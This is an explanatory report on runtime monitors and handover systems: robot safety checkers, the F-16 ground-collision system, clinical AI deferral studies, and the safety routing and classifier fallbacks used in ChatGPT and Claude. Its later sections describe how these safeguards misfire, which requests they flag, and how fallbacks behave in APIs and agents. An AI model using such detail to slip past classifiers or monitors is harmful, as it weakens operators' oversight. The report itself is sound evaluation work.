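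The researchers compared a perfect checker with three faulty ones. One misjudged the positions of objects, typically by about 10 centimetres in each direction, and the other two assumed that the arm responded too strongly or too weakly to commands. When the robot had only one proposed action, it completed 43.8% of the runs safely and violated a safety rule in 10.3%. Choosing among 75 actions with a perfect checker improved these figures to 49.8% and 4.5%. With the faulty checkers, the averages were 47.0% and 9.1%, so much of the safety benefit disappeared.

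Giving a faulty checker more actions to choose from can make it more likely to select an unsafe one. Suppose each proposed action independently has a 2% chance of being unsafe but rated safe by the checker. The chance that at least one such action is available is 10% with five proposals and 78% with 75. The checker may then select that action over a safe one because, for example, a path that brushes past someone's hand can be shorter than one that goes around it.

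In the hardest group of tasks near people, when the checker overestimated how strongly the arm responded, increasing the number of proposals from 30 to 75 lowered safe completion from 82% to 70% and raised violations from 10% to 18%. Khattar and colleagues picked out this group after seeing the results, and each figure comes from only 50 runs, so the finding shows that more proposals can make the arm less safe but not how often this happens. The pattern remained when they increased the number of runs to 90.

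A safety-first rule solved only part of the problem. The robot discards every action that the checker predicts will be unsafe, then picks the remaining action that makes the most progress. This stops it from accepting a predicted violation for the sake of progress, but not from picking an unsafe action that the checker wrongly predicts is safe. Khattar and colleagues applied the rule to saved decisions from 40 tasks, using the checker that misjudged positions. The number of decisions in which the rule picked an unsafe action rose from 95 with five proposals to 161 with 75 proposals.

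Part of that rise may come from counting different decisions. In 268 decisions, none of the first five proposals looked safe, so the rule picked nothing and the researchers left those decisions out of the count. With 75 proposals, the rule always picked something. The researchers also replayed saved decisions, so they could not see how a robot would have behaved if it had followed the rule throughout a task.

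Choosing randomly among the high-scoring actions, while favoring those with better scores, raised safe completion from 47.8% to 52.2% and cut violations from 9.5% to 7.2% with the checker that assumed too strong a response. It helped much less with the checker that misjudged positions. Adjusting the weights on safety and progress gave mixed results. For the checker that misjudged positions, the fitted weight on safety was zero, and violations rose slightly.

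### A ground-collision system in service

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) provides evidence from actual flights. It protects F-16 pilots from flying a working aircraft into the ground. The system predicts crashes from a digital terrain map and the aircraft's position and velocity (Doby, 2014, *F-16 collision avoidance system could save lives*). If a crash is imminent, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up.

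When the system should act depends on how much height the recovery needs. Suppose an aircraft dives over flat ground at 200 metres per second, at an angle of 30 degrees, so it loses 100 metres of height each second. If rolling upright takes one second and the aircraft then pulls up along an arc with a radius of 1,000 metres, it loses another 134 metres. The system must act by the time the aircraft is 234 metres above the ground, 2.3 seconds before it would otherwise crash. If it acted at 1,000 metres, it could interrupt a dive that the pilot intended to pull out of.

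Fighter pilots sometimes fly low on purpose, so unwanted interventions are a serious concern. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* ranks preventing nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft. An older system only told the pilot to pull up. Its warnings usually came late or at very low altitude, and some were false, according to a pilot's account in Fighter Sweep's *Viper Auto GCAS*.

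The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the newer system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, by the aircraft's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, reports 12 saves and 13 pilots. Neither page is dated, so the higher count may be more recent.

The strongest evidence that Auto-GCAS prevents crashes comes from cases where the pilot was unconscious and could not have recovered the aircraft. *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) describes one such case, considered the fourth confirmed save. Popular Science reports two more in Nevada, where the system took over at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet above the ground. When the pilot is conscious but distracted, it is harder to know whether the aircraft would have crashed without the system.

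Before the system entered service, Doby forecast that it would eliminate 90% of these F-16 crashes. The Air Force Research Laboratory claims that the system can prevent 98% of the fatal ones. A count of saves cannot confirm either figure because it omits crashes that the system failed to prevent. If there were three such crashes and 12 saves, the success rate would be 80%. Even 12 successes in 12 independent emergencies would show with 95% confidence only that the rate is at least 78%.

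Comparing the crash rates before and after the system's introduction would give better evidence. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* gives a baseline of 34 such F-16 crashes and 24 deaths between 1992 and 2004. A fair comparison would also need the number of later crashes, the hours flown and the number of aircraft with the system. Judging the system's drawbacks would require a count of unwanted activations, including any that put an aircraft in danger.

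Auto GCAS's record supports the runtime assurance design, in which a simple backup takes control only when waiting longer would be unsafe. It does not show that a monitor can detect a neural network's errors, because Auto GCAS is not a learned system and in most of these emergencies it overrides a human pilot. Auto GCAS can also compare the aircraft's path with a stored map of the ground, while a monitor checking a camera model often has no independent record of what the camera should have seen.

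## Clinical studies of monitoring and handover

In medicine, a later diagnosis can provide the independent record that camera monitors usually lack. If a model clears a mammogram (a breast X-ray) and a biopsy finds cancer a year later, researchers can count the case as a possible error. Hospitals also have a real fallback in their clinicians, whose readings of the same scans are often on file. Researchers can therefore measure how often clinicians are wrong on the cases a monitor rejects, which the break-even calculation requires.

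In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) studied 119 women in a Swiss screening programme whose cancers were diagnosed between screenings. When radiologists looked at the mammograms again, they found visible signs of cancer in 37 (31%) and none in the other 82. An error count based on later diagnoses therefore includes many cancers that radiologists could not see even on a second look.

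### Learning when to call a clinician

Most methods for learning to defer train the model and the handover rule together, but a hospital usually cannot retrain a commercial model. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) built CoDoC, a selector that leaves the model unchanged and uses only the model's confidence score. They described it in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, and *Nature Medicine* published a version of the study in 2023.

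CoDoC aims to improve sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the system flags, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the system clears. It learns its rule in four steps:

1. Collect past cases with the model's score, the clinician's reading and the confirmed diagnosis.
2. Estimate how common each score is among people with the disease and people without it, and how often the clinician is right at that score in each group.
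3. Smooth the estimates, because few past cases have any particular score.
4. Hand over the scores at which using the clinician would increase a weighted sum of sensitivity and specificity.

Suppose a range of scores just below the model's threshold contains 10% of the women with cancer and 1% of the women without it. The model clears all of them. If clinicians would flag 60% of the cancers and 20% of the healthy women in this range, handing these cases to clinicians raises sensitivity by 6 percentage points and lowers specificity by 0.2 percentage points. If sensitivity and specificity are weighted equally, CoDoC hands the cases over.

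The largest test used UK mammograms from 25,856 women, 414 of whom had confirmed breast cancer within 39 months. In the UK, two readers examine each mammogram and a third may settle disagreements. Dvijotham and colleagues used the recorded readings to calculate what would have happened under CoDoC, with either the first reader or the full two-reader process as the fallback.

| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
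|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| First reader alone | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| Two-reader process | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC with first reader, set for sensitivity | 72.6% | 91.8% |
| CoDoC with first reader, set for specificity | 64.4% | 96.5% |
| CoDoC with two-reader process, set for sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC with two-reader process, set for specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |

The last row shows the clearest improvement. Compared with the two-reader process alone, CoDoC found about three more cancers and gave about 200 fewer false positives. It needed 0.7 readings per woman instead of 2.1, which implies it handed over roughly a third of the cases. The paper's abstract reports 25% fewer false positives, but the rates in the table give a reduction of about 20%.

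At the sensitivity setting, with the two-reader process as the fallback, the system found 14 more cancers than the readers alone but also flagged about 250 more healthy women. The paper classes the resulting specificity as "non-inferior", but its margin was 5 percentage points, which would allow almost 1,300 extra false alarms in this group.

Dvijotham and colleagues also say that CoDoC with a single reader was more accurate than the two-reader process, with 15% of one reader's workload. In the table, that arrangement produced about 100 fewer false alarms but found about 13 fewer cancers, and a screening programme could reasonably reject it for that reason.

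### Tests in other populations

CoDoC also worked in a US population that was new to the diagnostic model, after learning its handover rule from other local cases. Of the 8,981 test cases, 174 had cancer. One setting raised sensitivity from the readers' 50.0% to 56.9%, and another raised specificity from 88.0% to 91.2%, with about half the usual number of readings. The 95% confidence interval for the sensitivity gain was 0.4 to 13.2 percentage points, so the true gain could be very small.

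Another US test used a model from different developers and 7,074 examinations at NYU Langone Health. CoDoC matched the readers' sensitivity of 96.7%, raised specificity from 84.5% to 90.9% and cut readings by 53%. The test included only about 30 cancers, so a single missed cancer changes the sensitivity by more than 3 points. It also counted a cancer only if a biopsy confirmed it within 120 days. Doctors usually order a biopsy because something looks suspicious, so a cancer that the readers missed could be recorded as a correct all-clear. This may partly explain why readers appear so much better here than in the UK, where researchers followed the women for 39 months.

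Dvijotham and colleagues avoided this problem in their tuberculosis study because everyone in it had a laboratory test. It used records of 23,954 people at three screening centres in Dhaka, half for training and half for testing. Five commercial AI systems examined chest X-rays to decide who needed the laboratory test, and CoDoC could hand the decision to a radiologist.

All five systems did better than the radiologists overall, but handing some cases over to radiologists improved the results of three systems. Specificity rose by 2.7, 1.7 and 5.0 percentage points, with no significant loss of sensitivity. For these gains, a radiologist had to read about one X-ray in every three or four. Radiologists read at least five X-rays for each unnecessary laboratory test avoided with the system that gained most, and about 16 with the one that gained least. Whether this saves money depends on what a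 reading and a laboratory test cost.

CoDoC did not improve the two strongest systems. To find out whether a better rule could have, the researchers let CoDoC hand over cases in up to ten separate score ranges and trained it on the test cases. Even then, it did only slightly better than the AI systems alone. No rule that uses only the confidence score could have helped much, though a rule that also used the X-ray might have. A hospital can run the same check on its own records before paying for a deferral system.

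### A monitor for brain haemorrhage detection

CoDoC needs the model's confidence score, which a commercial product may not reveal. Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, describe a monitor that needs only the product's answer. They tested it on almost 3,000 head scans with an AI tool that detects bleeding in the brain. The monitor works as follows:

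1. Five neural networks with different designs, all trained to detect bleeding, examine the same scan.
2. The monitor calculates the share of the five that agree with the main tool.
3. Thresholds turn this share into increased, similar or decreased confidence in the tool's answer.
4. The radiologist sees the level next to the answer and can accept it, look more closely or ask for a second opinion.

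The monitor helped most when the main tool reported bleeding. Carey reports in *Stanford AIDE lab proposes radiology AI safety monitoring model* that it raised the accuracy of these answers by up to 38.57%, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of cases. The benefit in a hospital also depends on whether radiologists correct the errors that the monitor flags.

When the tool reported no bleeding, the monitor's value depended on how common bleeding was. In outpatient settings, where about 5% of patients have a bleed, 98% of these answers were right. For example, if the tool reports no bleeding on 920 scans and is wrong about 18 of them, a monitor that flags half of the errors and 5% of the correct answers gives the radiologist nine useful alarms and 45 false ones. If 138 of the 920 answers were wrong, the same monitor would give 69 useful alarms and 39 false ones. Fang and colleagues found that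 false alarms often outweighed the benefit when bleeding was rare, and that the balance was best at a prevalence of 30%, which is typical of emergency departments.

A hospital therefore needs to know how common bleeding is in its own head scans before it sets the thresholds. In *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm* (Tombach, Krompaß and colleagues, 2026), 10.5% of 2,960 head scans showed bleeding. The study examined the AI tool's own confidence score as a threshold, which does not require training five more networks.

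The monitor tended to make mistakes on very faint bleeds and on features that look like blood. These are also hard for radiologists, so the monitor and the fallback can fail on the same cases. The monitor's performance differed by gender, age and race.

Each new task requires training the networks on scans with known answers. Performance was close to its best with 4,592 patients, a quarter of the training data. Four or five networks worked better than fewer.

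### Comparing signals on medical images

ConfidNet's contrasting results on tissue images and wildlife photographs showed that the best score varies between image collections. The best way to set a handover rule depends on the amount of data. CoDoC's smoothed estimates and a simpler search for the best thresholds gave nearly identical results on the large UK and tuberculosis datasets, but smoothing did better on the NYU data, which had only 26 cancers to learn from.

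Another possible signal is whether a radiologist is likely to disagree with the AI. *AI-clinician collaboration via disagreement prediction* (2023) used records from a deployed chest X-ray tool, whose output radiologists disagreed with in 6.5% of cases on average. It estimated that predicting these disagreements could reduce clinicians' workload by 4.8%, even if 5% of disagreements on urgent findings received a second reading. Disagreements are useful for training a monitor because they are known as soon as the radiologist finishes. But the radiologist may be wrong, and a monitor trained this way cannot learn to catch errors that the radiologist and the tool share.

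### The MASAI randomised trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested AI in a working Swedish screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. Random assignment makes the groups similar, so a large difference in results is likely to come from how the radiologists read the scans.

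In the AI group, software called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each examination scored 1 to 9, and two read each examination scored 10. The radiologists could see the scores, and the software also marked suspicious areas on examinations scored 8 or higher.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found at screening and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds the latest results, which include interval cancers, those diagnosed between screenings or within two years of the last one.

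| | AI-supported screening | Usual reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Screening detected 29% more cancers in the AI group, with 44% fewer readings and almost the same rate of false alarms. The time saved may be less than 44% if radiologists spend longer on examinations with marks.

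The interval cancer rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the result met their standard for being no worse than usual care, but it does not establish that AI reduced interval cancers. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the absolute difference as 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women, with a confidence interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more.

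AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the additional cancers would probably not otherwise have been diagnosed within two years. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm. An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, considers a real benefit more likely because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

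This also affects how to interpret the AI group's higher sensitivity. Researchers calculate sensitivity from the cancers known so far, about 420 in the AI group and 355 in the usual-reading group. Since participants were randomly assigned to groups of almost equal size, the usual-reading group probably has more undetected cancers. Counting those would lower that group's sensitivity further, but cancers that would never cause harm would make the AI group's advantage look more valuable than it is.

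In MASAI, radiologists in the AI group had risk scores and marks as well as a different division of work, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed. It also did not test a monitor that detects AI errors. The risk score estimates the chance of cancer, not the chance that the software is wrong. If the software wrongly gives a cancer a score of 3, one radiologist reads the scan instead of two, without the software's marks. An error monitor should send that case for more scrutiny. A trial of such a monitor could give every radiologist the same AI tool and randomly show or hide the monitor's alarms.

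*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a prospective study in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI result. If the AI score was above a set limit, the case went to a group discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This gave better results than the usual reading. Because the AI checked human decisions, the study is evidence for an independent second check but not for detecting errors made by AI.

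### Why results may change in a working clinic

CoDoC was tested on old readings, and Google DeepMind (2023), which helped develop it, described the medical settings as hypothetical. The radiologists had read those mammograms as part of their ordinary work. In a live system, they would know that the AI had handed them the case, and might search harder or recall more women to be safe.

A small change in readers' behaviour could cancel CoDoC's benefit. In the UK test, CoDoC with the two-reader process avoided about 200 false alarms and handed the cases of roughly 8,500 healthy women to readers. If knowing about the handover led readers to recall an extra 2.4% of those women, that reduction would disappear. Readers might also find more cancers, so only a study with live readers can show the net effect. Dvijotham and colleagues found that CoDoC improved sensitivity, specificity or both for every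 reader whose decisions it had not learned from, but that result also came from replayed readings.

The replay also cannot show how readers would perform if they received mostly hard cases, which was the concern raised earlier about learning to defer. Hard cases may also take longer to read, and the workload estimate counts readings rather than time. Suppose an easy reading takes 30 seconds and a hard one takes a minute. If CoDoC removes 1.4 easy readings per woman and leaves 0.7 hard ones, the number of readings falls by two-thirds but the reading time falls by only half.

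According to Fang and colleagues, doctors are more likely to use an AI answer when the system states its confidence clearly, but false alarms can add to doctors' mental load and reduce their trust in the system. In the outpatient example, five of every six alarms were false. If radiologists dismissed half of all alarms without checking, they would catch only four or five errors instead of nine. A high-confidence label could also do harm if it led them to look less carefully at a scan that the tool and all five networks had misread.

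Confirmed diagnoses often arrive too late to correct a system quickly. Enrollment of women in MASAI ended in December 2022, and its interval cancer results appeared in January 2026. By then, a hospital may have new scanners or software, or a different mix of patients. The methods described earlier for adjusting a threshold during use need much faster feedback.

A single clinic also sees few interval cancers. At the rate in MASAI's usual-reading group, a clinic that screens 10,000 women a year would expect about 18, and chance alone would typically move that number up or down by about four. If a failing monitor raised the rate by a quarter, the clinic would see four or five more cases a year, too few to distinguish from ordinary variation.

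## AI assistants that change models during use

A single clinic sees too few cancers to judge a monitor quickly. The operator of a popular AI assistant has more than enough conversations to judge one, but rarely learns how they turned out. It has no equivalent of a later diagnosis to show whether a reply helped someone in distress, or whether a question about toxins came from a student or from someone planning a poisoning.

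OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude have both switched models when an automated check flagged a message. OpenAI's safety routing sent sensitive messages to a model the company expected to answer them better. Anthropic's safeguards send requests flagged as risky to a weaker model to limit misuse, so a harmless question flagged by mistake can get a worse answer.

### Safety routing in ChatGPT

ChatGPT already had a selector when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a fast model for most questions, a slower model that reasons at length before answering, and a router that chooses between them. The choice depends on the type and difficulty of the conversation, the tools it needs and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI trains the router on records of when users change models, which answers they prefer and, where it can measure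 this, which are correct.

On September 2, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced another use for the router. The system would soon send some conversations to a reasoning model when it detected signs of acute distress, regardless of which model the person had selected. In OpenAI's tests, reasoning models had followed safety guidelines more consistently.

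Users noticed the switching in late September. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded that OpenAI had begun testing the system on "sensitive and emotional topics" (Willison, 2025), a much broader category than acute distress. The router selected a model for each message, and each switch was temporary. ChatGPT would name the active model if a user asked, but The Decoder reports that it did not otherwise notify users.

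TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reports that many paying subscribers were angry about losing the model they had chosen. Others found the system patronising. It was also unclear how sensitive a topic had to be to trigger a switch, as heise's *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics* points out. The same article mentions lawsuits over a teenager's suicide, which help explain why OpenAI might have preferred to switch models too often rather than too rarely.

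In *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, one user, Lex (2025), examines 48 exchanges with records of which model answered. Lex compares two requests to condense the assistant's last reply. The model the user had selected answered the plain request. When the user praised the assistant by a nickname before making the same request, an unannounced model labelled gpt-5-chat-safety answered instead. Lex argues that silently replacing the model a customer chose may breach consumer law.

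The example shows that the router could move a harmless message to another model, but not how often this happened, because 48 exchanges built around one user's nicknamed persona do not represent ordinary use. Lex also did not measure how many people in real distress the router missed.

When a monitor looks for something rare, most of its alarms are likely to be false. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Suppose a hypothetical router switched models for 90% of these messages and wrongly did so for 1% of all others. In a million messages, it would make 450 correct switches and almost 10,000 false ones, so about 96% of its switches would be unnecessary. OpenAI acknowledges this problem. A false switch does far less damage than a medical false alarm that leads to an unnecessary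 biopsy, but it may still give someone a slower or more guarded reply.

### Separating routing from retraining

Within about a month, OpenAI changed where the router sent sensitive messages. On October 3, it released a retrained version of GPT-5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* report that this version handled signs of distress as well as the reasoning model did. If a user had chosen automatic selection or a model without reasoning, the router now sent sensitive messages to GPT-5 Instant, which replied faster than the reasoning model.

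Later that month, OpenAI announced that replies falling short of its standards in sensitive conversations had become 65% to 80% less common. This drop does not measure the effect of routing, because retraining the default model made a large difference on its own. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) shows this by comparing the August and October versions of that model on the same difficult conversations. The table gives the share of replies that contained no disallowed content, as judged by another language model.

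| Subject of the conversation | August version | October version |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Delusions, psychosis or mania | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Intent to self-harm | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| Instructions for self-harm | 80.5% | 89.0% |

OpenAI chose conversations that its existing models handled badly, so these error rates are much higher than in ordinary use. The October version's accuracy on a test of short factual questions fell slightly, from 46% to 44%.

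The 65% to 80% reductions come from real traffic, where retraining and routing could both have contributed. OpenAI attributes the 65% reduction for self-harm to the improved model and additional safeguards together, and gives no separate figure for the router.

The closest available evidence is a comparison of the new GPT-5 with GPT-4o, an older model that many subscribers preferred. When a GPT-4o user was switched, GPT-5 answered instead. Clinicians judged replies to difficult conversations and found that GPT-5 gave 39% fewer undesirable replies on severe mental health symptoms, 42% fewer on emotional reliance and 52% fewer on self-harm. Pairs of clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable in only 71% to 77% of cases.

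Those percentages describe how much a switch could help with the messages that the router moves. If it moved 70% of messages about self-harm, and these were representative, GPT-4o users would get about 36% fewer undesirable replies on the subject (0.7 × 52%). Someone already using the new GPT-5 Instant would see no benefit, because the router would send the message to the same model.

### What became of the routing

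OpenAI later withdrew the general router from free users and those on its $5 subscription. These users then received GPT-5.2 Instant by default, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. In February 2026, OpenAI removed from ChatGPT both GPT-4o, which many rerouted users had wanted, and the original GPT-5 models, including the one that had answered them. In March, OpenAI still mentioned automatic selection as an option for business customers.

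By May, OpenAI was describing a different approach. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes further training and "safety summaries", but does not mention switching models. The summaries are short notes about worrying remarks in a person's earlier conversations. A separate model writes them, and ChatGPT uses them only when they bear on a serious safety concern. They can reveal a risk that no single message would show. For example, someone might mention wanting to hurt a colleague, then a week later ask an ordinary-looking question about that colleague's routine.

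In OpenAI's tests across several conversations, the updates improved the rate of safe replies from GPT-5.5 Instant by 39% for suicide and self-harm, and by 52% for harm to others. Users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the summaries. These results also come from difficult test cases that OpenAI designed, and they do not measure how well the 2025 router worked.

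The change of approach makes sense because OpenAI had already trained the default model to handle distress about as well as the reasoning model. Routing could therefore add little benefit, and it would still cause delay and complaints.

### Claude Fable 5's fallback

Anthropic cannot solve its problem in the same way, because the ability it wants to withhold from criminals is one that it wants other users to have. It released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that check every request. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, list three targets at launch: offensive cybersecurity, biology and the life sciences, and attempts to extract the model's reasoning. In Anthropic's apps, the process works as follows:

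1. The classifiers examine the user's message and everything else the model reads, including files, search results and memories of earlier conversations.
2. If no classifier fires, Fable 5 answers.
3. If one fires, the system runs the request on a less capable Opus model. This can also happen after Fable 5 has begun to answer.
4. The user sees a notice, and a label identifies the model that answered.
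5. The conversation stays on Opus until the user changes it back.

The notice addresses one of the main objections to ChatGPT's routing. Users can also turn off automatic switching. If they do, a flagged request pauses the conversation, and they can edit the message or send it to a weaker model.

Because of the last step, a false alarm can affect more messages than it did in ChatGPT, where the system made a new decision for each message. If a question about a virus moves a conversation to Opus, a later request to plan a budget also goes to Opus unless the user switches back. Even if the user does switch back, the flagged question is still part of the conversation and may trigger the classifier again.

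For developers who use Fable 5 in their own software, however, Anthropic's programming interface (API) refuses a flagged request unless that call includes a fallback. Bricken and colleagues warn that features such as a retry button often build their own calls and can leave the fallback out. After the same false alarm, one product built on Fable 5 can therefore return an answer from Opus while another returns no answer.

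Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology requests blocked, knowing that this would inconvenience harmless users. The alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months while it developed a more precise classifier. Beneficial and harmful biology research are difficult to separate because they can involve the same steps. For example, scientists making a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic therefore added a safety margin, a range of requests that the classifier blocks even though they are very likely harmless.

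In August, Anthropic narrowed this margin. It rewrote its rules for which biology requests to block, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. In its own testing, the update cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. People could now ask Fable 5 to interpret a laboratory result or explain a symptom, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus.

A fall of 85% benefits users only if the classifier still catches the dangerous requests. For example, of 1,000 fallbacks before the update, 20 might have been for dangerous requests and 980 for harmless ones. If the 150 fallbacks that remained included all 20, the new classifier would be much better. If the update had instead removed 85% of fallbacks at random, the fall would be the same, but the classifier would catch only about three of the 20. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still "generally"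 fires on harmful requests and on dual-use ones, which have both good and bad uses, but it does not say what share the classifier catches.

### Rules for the later models

By September 2026, the model Claude switched to depended on the original model and the subject. The table combines the rules in Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* and *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, which also cover Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5.

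| Subject of the flagged request | Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-use biology | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | No switch |
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Some work on building advanced language models | An Opus model | Opus 5 | No switch |
| Extracting the model's reasoning | An Opus model | Blocked | Blocked |

Whether a model is an acceptable fallback can depend on the subject. Anthropic considers Opus 5 less capable than Fable 5 at long biology research projects, so it lets Opus 5 answer those requests, with safeguards similar to those on Opus 4.8. In cybersecurity, Opus 5 falls back to Opus 4.8.

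On its help page for Fable 5, Anthropic does not give the share of conversations that switch models, but it warns that even routine cybersecurity work will have high fallback rates. On the page for Opus 5 and 5.5, it says only that most requests will not encounter a fallback. Anthropic also charges for some requests that it refuses before any answer appears, to discourage organised attacks on its safeguards. It charges for these refusals in biology, reasoning extraction and language-model development, where it reports its lowest false-positive rates, but not in cybersecurity. This suggests that cybersecurity users face more false alarms, but Anthropic does not publish the rates.

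### Benchmark scores with and without fallback

Independent testers provide some of the missing figures. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collects their results for Fable 5 with its early classifiers and Opus 4.8 as the fallback. Vals AI, a model evaluation company, tested Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The score was 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5 refused. When Vals AI counted every refusal as a failure, the score fell to 55.56%, and Fable 5 dropped from second place to 94th.

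If both scores use the same set of answers, the fall of 37.6 percentage points is the share of questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 then got right, not the accuracy lost by switching to Opus 4.8. Fable 5 therefore refused at least 37.6% of the questions, and at most 44.4%, because it answered 55.6% correctly. This means Opus 4.8 was right on at least 85% of the questions it took over. Even if Fable 5 would have answered all of them correctly, the switch lowered the total score by at most 6.8 points.

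These were exam questions, so the result is mainly evidence of how many harmless requests the early classifiers caught. A student using the app would usually still have gotten a correct answer, but a developer who had not set up the fallback would have gotten no answer to about two questions in five.

Averages over many subjects hide this effect. On the Vals Index, which covers more kinds of work, counting refusals as failures lowered the score only from 75.14% to 74.92%. Artificial Analysis found that about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index triggered a fallback to another model, most of them science questions. Based on these figures, an operator choosing a model for general office work could ignore fallbacks, but they would matter to a company that makes software for biologists.

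Falling back to a weaker model is likely to reduce performance more on long tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, which tests AI agents on such tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed without a switch, compared with 15.8% for Opus 4.8. Where Opus 4.8 took over some or all of the work, the pass rate was 17.6%. The drop from 22.8% to 17.6% does not isolate the effect of switching, because the two figures come from different tasks, and the flagged ones may have been harder or easier.

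The reported figures are also not entirely consistent. The evaluators said that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks, but its overall pass rate of 22.0% implies that only about 15% of tasks involved a switch. The evaluators may have counted refusals and switches differently.

Each way of scoring answers a different question:

- A score with fallback estimates what someone using Anthropic's apps will get.
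- A score that counts refusals as failures estimates what a developer will get without a fallback.
- A score on the answered questions alone describes Fable 5's own ability, but only on the questions that its classifiers let through.
- A score with the classifiers switched off would show what the model could do for a criminal who got past them. Outside testers could not obtain one, because Anthropic had not released the version without these safeguards, Mythos 5, to the public.

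Testers who do not record refusals can easily mistake them for real failures. *Fallbacks*, part of the instructions for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, notes that a refused task typically scores zero, as a failed one does. The software therefore records which model answered each request. But when Fable 5 declines and Opus answers instead, the software cannot record why Fable 5 declined, because Anthropic's API does not report the reason. Testers can count these switches but cannot reliably tell which involved biology and which involved cybersecurity.

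None of these scores measures the safeguard's benefit. A fallback that lowered a benchmark score by 10 points might greatly reduce the help available to someone building a weapon, or hardly reduce it at all. Measuring that reduction requires testing the system on harmful tasks with and without the switch.

### Agents that switch during a task

A false alarm during an agent's work can affect more than a single answer. The classifiers check what the model reads, so an agent may trigger one by opening a file or web page that the user has never seen. When several Claude agents share a job, only the one that triggered the classifier moves to Opus and the others stay on Fable 5, so the finished work can combine the output of two models. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, early testers found the switch recorded in a separate log and not in the answer, so they had to search the logs to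 learn which model had done what.

OpenAI uses a similar switch in Codex, its programming agent. If its checks flag a request as possible cyber misuse, Codex may send it to the older GPT-5.2, according to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*. Users can verify their identity to regain access to the newer model. When this rerouting began with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, OpenAI had not yet added notices to tell users about it, as a statement in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* shows.

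OpenAI expected the switch to affect "a very small portion of traffic", but that portion can still be a large part of one profession's work. If security tasks make up 1% of all requests and the checks reroute half of them, the switch affects only 0.5% of traffic, but security specialists lose the better model for half of their security tasks.

### What random assignment would add

Unlike benchmarks, evidence from public use shows how common the relevant requests are. But the companies define the categories, choose the graders and decide which percentages to publish. They also measure replies but not what happened to people afterwards.

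OpenAI's figures for real traffic compare different periods, and between August and October 2025 its users, their topics and its detection methods could all have changed along with the model. OpenAI warns that future measurements may not be comparable with past ones. Monitoring based on averages has the same problem. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of o4-mini less than a week after release because automated tools had detected more flagged content. That was probably a sensible precaution, but a change in what people ask can also increase the number of flags.

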